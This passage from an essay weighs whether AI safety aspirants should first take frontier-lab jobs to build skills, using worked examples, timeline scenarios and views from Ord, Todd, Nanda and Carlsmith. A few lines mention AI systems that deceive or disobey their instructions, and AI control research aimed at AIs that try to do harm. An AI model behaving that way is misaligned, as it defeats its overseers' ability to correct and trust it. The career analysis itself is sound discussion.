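A person who left Anthropic after the flotation might have to wait some time before doing as Barnes did. Financial Express reports that shares will be released in stages until after the company's results for the second quarter of 2027. An evaluator who wants to hire that person now must either wait or keep them off work on Anthropic's models, which they probably understand best. Coxon's case shows that even moving between labs doesn't end a conflict of interest. He truthfully said that he had nothing more to gain from praising Anthropic, but he owned shares in its main competitor.

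### Do the precautions work?

80,000 Hours recommends savings, outside friends and regular review, but cites no test of these precautions. The case for them therefore depends on whether they address the reasons people stay.

The engineer in the example is worried about giving up $2 million, not about paying rent after resigning. Deciding before joining how much money is enough, and selling shares as they vest, would probably help more than having savings. Selling also gives the employee less financial reason to think well of the company.

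Friends outside the company are a sensible guard against social conformity, but they have to be willing to ask awkward questions, and old friends can be too polite. They also need to be independent of the lab, which a friend at a nonprofit that depends on donations from Anthropic's staff may not be. Friends who all worry about AI can be wrong together, just as colleagues can, so an employee is better off listening to both groups than only to the one they agreed with at the start.

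The advice to keep reconsidering whether to leave is the easiest to follow badly. A busy person will put the question off, and someone whose views have drifted will answer it according to their new views. Reviewing the decision twice a year with someone outside the company, using notes the employee made before joining, would at least show what had changed. The outsider would still have to rely on the employee's account of the work, much of which may be confidential.

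A leaving date helps most with the comfortable employee whom Expert 1 described, because it makes leaving the default unless the employee can give a reason to stay. Sometimes there is a good reason, such as a move to the company's safety team, and a strict date could push people out just as their work became useful. One solution is to allow an extension only if someone named in advance, who has no stake in the company, agrees that the job has become safety work.

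Even a moderately effective precaution would be worth taking. In the first version of the worked example, each extra percentage point in the chance of leaving for safety work is worth 0.14 years of ordinary safety work. Setting a leaving date would involve an awkward conversation or two, but if it raised that chance from 60% to 80%, it would add 2.8 years.

Career advisers could test this by suggesting a leaving date to a random half of the people who tell them they are taking a lab job to learn, giving the other half the usual advice, and comparing the two groups later. As in the study proposed earlier, 93 people in each group would probably be enough to detect a large difference, but the advisers would have to wait several years for the result.

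## Is there still time to learn first and do safety work later?

Even someone who leaves a lab on schedule wastes the training if companies and governments have already made the most important decisions. In the worked example, a person had ten working years in which safety work could still affect how the arrival of transformative AI turns out. Many people who advise on these careers now think that period may be much shorter.

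### Learning early, working late

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, made the general case for learning first in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He thought that the further away a danger is, the less people can tell about what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may later find out that it was the wrong one, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway.

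Learning, by contrast, is more valuable early, because people have longer to use the skill and can often apply it to whatever problem turns out to be important. Ord counted education, better time management and political influence as self-improvement, but only if the gain lasts and takes little effort to maintain.

Ord's advice depended on how much time was left before human-level AI. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. With that much time, Ord thought doing specific research then might be worth less than a tenth as much as doing it later. He expected the best career advice to change over the decades, from building a movement to gathering flexible resources and then to specialist technical work.

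If 2040 were still the right date, someone starting in 2026 would have 14 years, and in the worked example, spending three of them in a harmless lab job would be worthwhile. Shorter forecasts weaken the case for learning first, but this is consistent with Ord's reasoning, which favours direct work once the danger is close.

Ord later added a reason, which he credited to Owen Cotton-Barratt, to start some direct work early. If the danger comes sooner than expected, fewer people will have worked on it, so each person's contribution will matter more. Early work is therefore a hedge against an early catastrophe, when people still in training would be no help.

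### The worked example with fewer years

In the worked example, a year of safety work is worth 1 from someone without lab experience and 2 from someone with it. Suppose the person spends three years at a lab, does no harm there and is certain to leave for safety work. If they work T years in total, the lab plan is worth 2(T − 3) and going straight into safety work is worth T, so the lab plan is better only if T is more than six. The last column uses the earlier assumption that people also improve in safety jobs, so that after three years a year of their work is worth 1.5.

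| Working years left (T) | Lab first | Straight into safety work | Straight in, and improving there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 10 | 8 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 14 | 10 | 13.5 |

With five years left, the lab plan does less good than starting safety work now, even on these generous terms. If people improve in safety jobs too, the lab plan does more good only if more than nine years are left. Under the simpler assumption, an 80% chance of leaving the lab, rather than certainty, raises the threshold to more than eight years. If each year at the lab does harm worth 0.3, and people who stay keep doing that harm, the threshold is a little over ten years.

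A shorter stay at the lab might still be worthwhile. Suppose each year there adds a third of a point to the annual value of the person's later safety work, which gives the same doubling after three years. With five years left, one year at the lab followed by four of safety work is worth 5.3, slightly more than the 5 from starting safety work immediately. With T years left, the best length of stay is (T − 3)/2 years, so the person should skip the lab if three years or fewer are left.

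The advantage of that one-year stay is small and would probably disappear if the person could also have learned in a safety job. The person would also have to leave when leaving costs the most. The engineer with the Anthropic shares in the earlier example would give up about $2.5 million by leaving after a year.

### What 80,000 Hours did about shorter timelines

In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping the world through the arrival of AGI. It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It suggested that readers consider shortening their "impact-payoff horizons", meaning the time between starting a project and seeing it do good. A plan to spend three years learning at a lab before doing safety work has an unusually long horizon.

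The 80,000 Hours job board went further in July 2026. In *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board*, its manager explained that it would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The manager thought it "quite plausible" that transformative AI would arrive within five years, called the situation "all-hands-on-deck", and had seen faster progress than expected since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

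But the board kept junior jobs in those fields, and planned to widen its criteria for them slightly, because they offer career capital. The manager hoped people who took them would later work on transformative AI. Some charities, for example, train their staff to put realistic probabilities on their beliefs and to compare options by expected value. The manager thought these skills were very useful in AI work and hard to learn elsewhere.

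Sending beginners to train at a charity is consistent with saying that everyone is needed now, because beginners give up less while they learn. If an untrained year is worth only 0.5, the lab plan in the simpler version of the worked example breaks even at four years instead of six. A beginner whom no safety organisation will hire gives up almost nothing, while an experienced manager who could run a safety organisation tomorrow gives up a lot.

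The decision still does little to support building skills at a lab. Someone who only needs good judgement and some management experience can get them in a junior job at a malaria charity, without the harm of speeding up AI. Labs are better for learning skills that the charity can't teach, such as training large models.

"Quite plausible" within five years is also a weaker claim than it may sound. The manager thought transformative AI quite likely by 2040, which is consistent with it arriving in anywhere from five to fourteen years. The table's advice for five years is the opposite of its advice for fourteen.

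### Todd's three scenarios

In May 2026, Benjamin Todd told 80,000 Hours that he plans around three scenarios. In the fastest, AI companies automate their own research within a couple of years, and AGI follows around 2030, or even as early as 2028. In the second, bottlenecks delay this automation until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stop improving or become too expensive to scale, and progress stalls, perhaps for several decades.

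Todd took the fastest scenario seriously partly because of who believed in it. Jack Clark of Anthropic had put the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 60%. Todd was shocked, on a visit to the San Francisco Bay Area in February, to hear forecasters whose records he respected give a 10% chance of it happening in 2026. He said that once AI can do the research, each company could run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers. The research group Forethought thinks this could plausibly compress five years of progress into one.

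In *Your Biggest Lever*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview from the same month, Todd also explained how progress could stall. Companies have increased computing power quickly by taking over capacity at existing chip factories. They have nearly used up that capacity, and new factories take longer to build, so growth will probably slow in the late 2020s. If AI still can't do AI research by about 2032, the last obstacles might take a long time to clear. As Todd remembered it, even *AI 2027* left about a 10% chance that powerful AI would arrive after 2050. He would not bet on a long plateau, and the job board's manager called one very unlikely.

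Clark and others at the labs may see progress before outsiders do, but they also work for companies that depend on investors' belief in rapid progress. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to give a precise date, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates.

Planning for a range is harder than planning for its average. Suppose a person has the probabilities in the table, would do no harm at the lab, and would certainly leave after three years. The net gains come from the formulas above, and all the other numbers are invented.

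| Years left | Probability | Net gain from going to the lab first | Importance of each year's safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | −3 | 4 |
| 7 | 40% | +1 | 2 |
| 20 | 20% | +14 | 1 |

If a year of safety work is equally important in every scenario, the lab plan gains 2 on average. All of that advantage comes from the slow scenario, which has only a one in five chance. But many people think work matters more if AI arrives soon, because the world will be less prepared and fewer people will be working on the risks. With the weights in the last column, the lab plan loses 1.2 on average. So two people who agree on every forecast could still disagree about taking the job if they weight the scenarios differently.

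Todd described this argument for acting as if time is short, and gave the best reply to it. A student who has just started university may not have graduated by 2029, so they can do little in the fastest scenario. After ten years of rising through government, the same person might help 10 or 100 times as much. Todd therefore thinks that younger people should usually bet on a somewhat longer timeline, and that established people, who gain less from more preparation, can concentrate on the short one.

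He added that the best year to aim for is when a person's rising ability crosses the falling importance of the work. More exactly, waiting is worthwhile as long as ability grows faster, in percentage terms, than importance falls. A student's ability may double in two years, while a senior researcher's may hardly change. But Todd's example involved a decade in government, and nobody has shown that three years at a lab make a person 10 times as useful. The worked example assumes that those three years double a person's usefulness.

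He also told The Cognitive Revolution that there may still be important things to do after AGI arrives, for another 10 or 15 years if the change is slow. He thought everybody should plan for at least five or ten years, and that a year of training that makes someone 20% more productive makes up for the time it took in about four or five years.

The last claim is slightly optimistic if the person does nothing else useful during the training year. They lose one year's work and then gain a fifth of a year's work annually, so they break even six years after starting the training. Over five years, they do 4.8 years' worth of work, though a little useful work during the training year would make up the difference. With five years left, this kind of training therefore comes close to breaking even, whereas three years at a lab is a clear loss.

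In his advice to 80,000 Hours, Todd leaned towards trying direct work first. He said people have made dramatic career changes within months by taking a short course on AI risk, talking to people at organisations they might join, applying widely and producing a piece of work to show employers. He admitted that many of the jobs are very competitive, and said people who get no offers can spend a year or two learning something useful in a start-up, in government or on another problem, then try again. They could also do this at a lab, but he did not mention labs in that answer.

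### Do the skills keep their value?

The calculations so far assume that what a person learns at a lab stays useful. That was reasonable when engineers wrote nearly all the code themselves. Todd said in 2026 that engineers were each starting to manage about ten AI agents, and felt busier than before because the agents produced more code than anyone could review.

He expects this to make the remaining human skills more valuable for a while. When AI does part of a job, the parts it can't do become the bottleneck, and employers pay more for them. He gives the example of radiologists, who spend only about a third of their time reading scans. AI is good at that task, yet their employment has risen. The same could happen to researchers who can tell whether a result is real or an accident of the experiment's setup.

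Such a period may be short. Todd pointed out that some measures of AI's abilities grow as much as eightfold a year. At that speed, AI could go from doing 0.5% of a job to 4% after one year, 32% after two and nearly everything after three. An engineer who joined a lab at the start to learn that job would have about three years before AI took it over.

Todd thinks skills gain the most value when they are hard for AI to automate, complement AI, produce something the world could use far more of, and take other people a long time to learn. By that standard, writing routine training code is a poor reason to spend three years at a lab, and learning to design and check large experiments is a better one. In SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026), he recommended moving repeatedly to whatever bottleneck AI can't yet clear. But people who have to keep moving get less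 time to use each skill they learn.

Even a gradual loss in the value of lab experience makes a large difference to the plan. In the worked example, lab experience adds 1 to each later year of safety work, and the person has to make up for three lost years. If that advantage shrinks by 20% a year, the break-even career lengthens from six years to a little over seven. If it shrinks by a third a year, the yearly gains are 1, then 0.67, then 0.44 and so on. Their total never reaches the 3 needed to make up for the lost years, so the plan never breaks even, however long the career.

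This is why Ord limited self-improvement to gains that last with little upkeep. Some career capital may last better than coding skill does. A former employee will still know the people they worked with, at least until those people leave too, and money stays useful in most scenarios.

AI also makes it easier to learn outside a frontier company. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told Rob Wiblin in 2025 that anyone entering a field without using language models was making a mistake. He thought the models were poor at expert work but good at junior-level work, so they lowered the barriers for newcomers. He suggested asking a model to set exercises on a research paper, or explaining the paper to the model and asking what the explanation got wrong or left out. A student can do this as well as a lab employee can. It doesn't replace a good manager, though, and Nanda considered mentorship one of the most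 useful ways into research.

Nanda's view of doctorates applies to lab jobs too. He told Wiblin that people should treat a doctorate as a place to learn and leave when something better comes along. By the same rule, someone who planned to spend three years at a lab would leave after one if a good safety job came up. Nanda had persuaded one student to drop out a few years early to join his team, and he joked in the full 80,000 Hours transcript that the most important thing he had done was "not wasting five years of my life in a PhD". But he also thought doctorates could be better than company jobs for people who want to learn to set their own research direction, because a supervisor is less likely than a manager to stop them.

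### Joining to work instead of to learn

When time is short, a safety job at a lab has an advantage over training for a later one, because the person starts helping straight away. One researcher who was about to join a lab's safety team made this argument in 2025. Outsiders have to publish an idea and hope that someone at the lab reads and uses it, while a team's manager at the lab has the job of persuading colleagues that the team's work matters. If AGI is near, ideas from outside may not reach the lab in time.

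The same researcher also saw weaknesses in this argument. Most promising approaches to AI safety began outside the labs. AI control, for instance, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they try to, came largely from Redwood Research. Also, many more people want jobs on lab safety teams than the labs can hire, so each recruit may be easy to replace.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, said he joined Anthropic mainly to do direct work. In Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explained that he would help write the description of how Anthropic's model, Claude, should think and behave, and that he thought his background suited him unusually well to this. He also expected to learn a great deal about how companies build frontier AI, even if he did not stay, and this was important to his decision. But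 he joined as an established expert with a specific job to do, so he is a poor model for a beginner who wants to build skills.

Carlsmith thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan for superintelligence. He still thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, because it could do things that few others could, such as studying dangerous behaviour in frontier models and sharing the results. He did not think his decision to work there depended on that view, since a person can do good work at an organisation that is harmful overall.

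Carlsmith himself raised the most direct objection to his new job, which is that better instructions may do little to prevent a catastrophe, because one is more likely to come from an AI that disobeys its instructions than from one that follows badly written ones. He gave this some weight but thought the work was worth trying. Other critics think the priority is to halt or slow frontier development, and that people can push for this more effectively from outside the companies. Carlsmith replied that a pause only provides time for research on making AI safe, so somebody has to do that research, and that companies can help bring about a pause by sharing evidence of danger. He had no real answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent, and accepted that he was adding to the problem.

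Commenters pressed him about equity. He planned to accept it for now, partly because he might donate some of it, and to keep reconsidering. An Anthropic employee explained that the company matches employees' donations of equity. It adds three dollars for each dollar early staff give, on up to half of their equity, and one dollar for each dollar later staff give, on up to a quarter. Another commenter answered that time was running out and that a fortune would be useless if the world ended before anyone spent it. Money, like skills, can come too late to help, so people who stay to earn more for safety work should consider when they will be able to give it.

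Nanda's case for direct work is more practical. He told Wiblin that joining a lab because one cares about safety is probably better than nothing, but that people do much better with a plan. At DeepMind, a few senior people persuade the rest of the company to adopt safety measures. Most of the safety staff help by giving them evidence that a technique works and takes few resources, or by writing the code, because busy managers more readily accept finished changes.

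Nanda also thought that safety research that never makes a model more useful is probably bad research, because the purpose of safety research is to make models do what people want. Wiblin objected that companies would then do the work anyway, for profit. Nanda answered that they would do it late and in a hurry. The usual remedy for bad behaviour is to train the model on more examples of good behaviour. He thought this would fail against deception, so he wanted other methods ready in advance. His answer explains why a company may need safety staff who plan ahead, but it doesn't address the concern of people like Expert 9, who think that making models more useful mostly speeds up the race.

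Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, told Wiblin that some ways to reduce AI risk are open only to a competitive frontier company. Critics reply that by staying competitive, Anthropic makes other companies race harder, which may cancel out the good its research does. Karnofsky's family has a stake in Anthropic, so he can't count as a neutral judge of that dispute.

Influence is the other reason to join now. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, described an argument he traced to Redwood Research, that a handful of people who care about the risks could take important actions inside a company at critical moments. Todd agreed that the first few might find easy improvements. But he thought most people can't last at a company whose mission they reject and tend to quit within a couple of years, as nearly everyone especially concerned about safety at OpenAI had done. That is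 too short a time to gain influence, though it might be about right for learning.

Nanda would advise people to join a lab that cares little about safety only if they know how to get things done in a large organisation, spot opportunities for themselves, are at ease with colleagues they disagree with and keep their own opinions under pressure. He doubted that he was good enough at the last of these himself. A recent graduate is unlikely to have experience of large organisations, or to know yet how well their opinions hold up under pressure.

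Todd thinks people disagree about lab jobs mainly because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Those who think it very likely, and who expect alignment research to fail, see a long pause as the only hope and lab work as useless or harmful. People who think humanity will probably avoid catastrophe, but could improve its chances, are much keener on working at the labs. He also warns that it is suspiciously convenient to conclude that the most useful job is at a famous, fast-growing company that pays well, and he wants anyone who reaches that conclusion to have a concrete strategy.

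None of these arguments supports taking a capabilities job for the training. Carlsmith, Nanda and the researcher who wrote about joining a safety team were all discussing work that might start reducing the risks in the first year. A reader of the researcher's post suggested that people ask how they could have a hugely positive impact in the next 12 months, and an engineer who had joined a lab to learn would have to answer that they couldn't yet.
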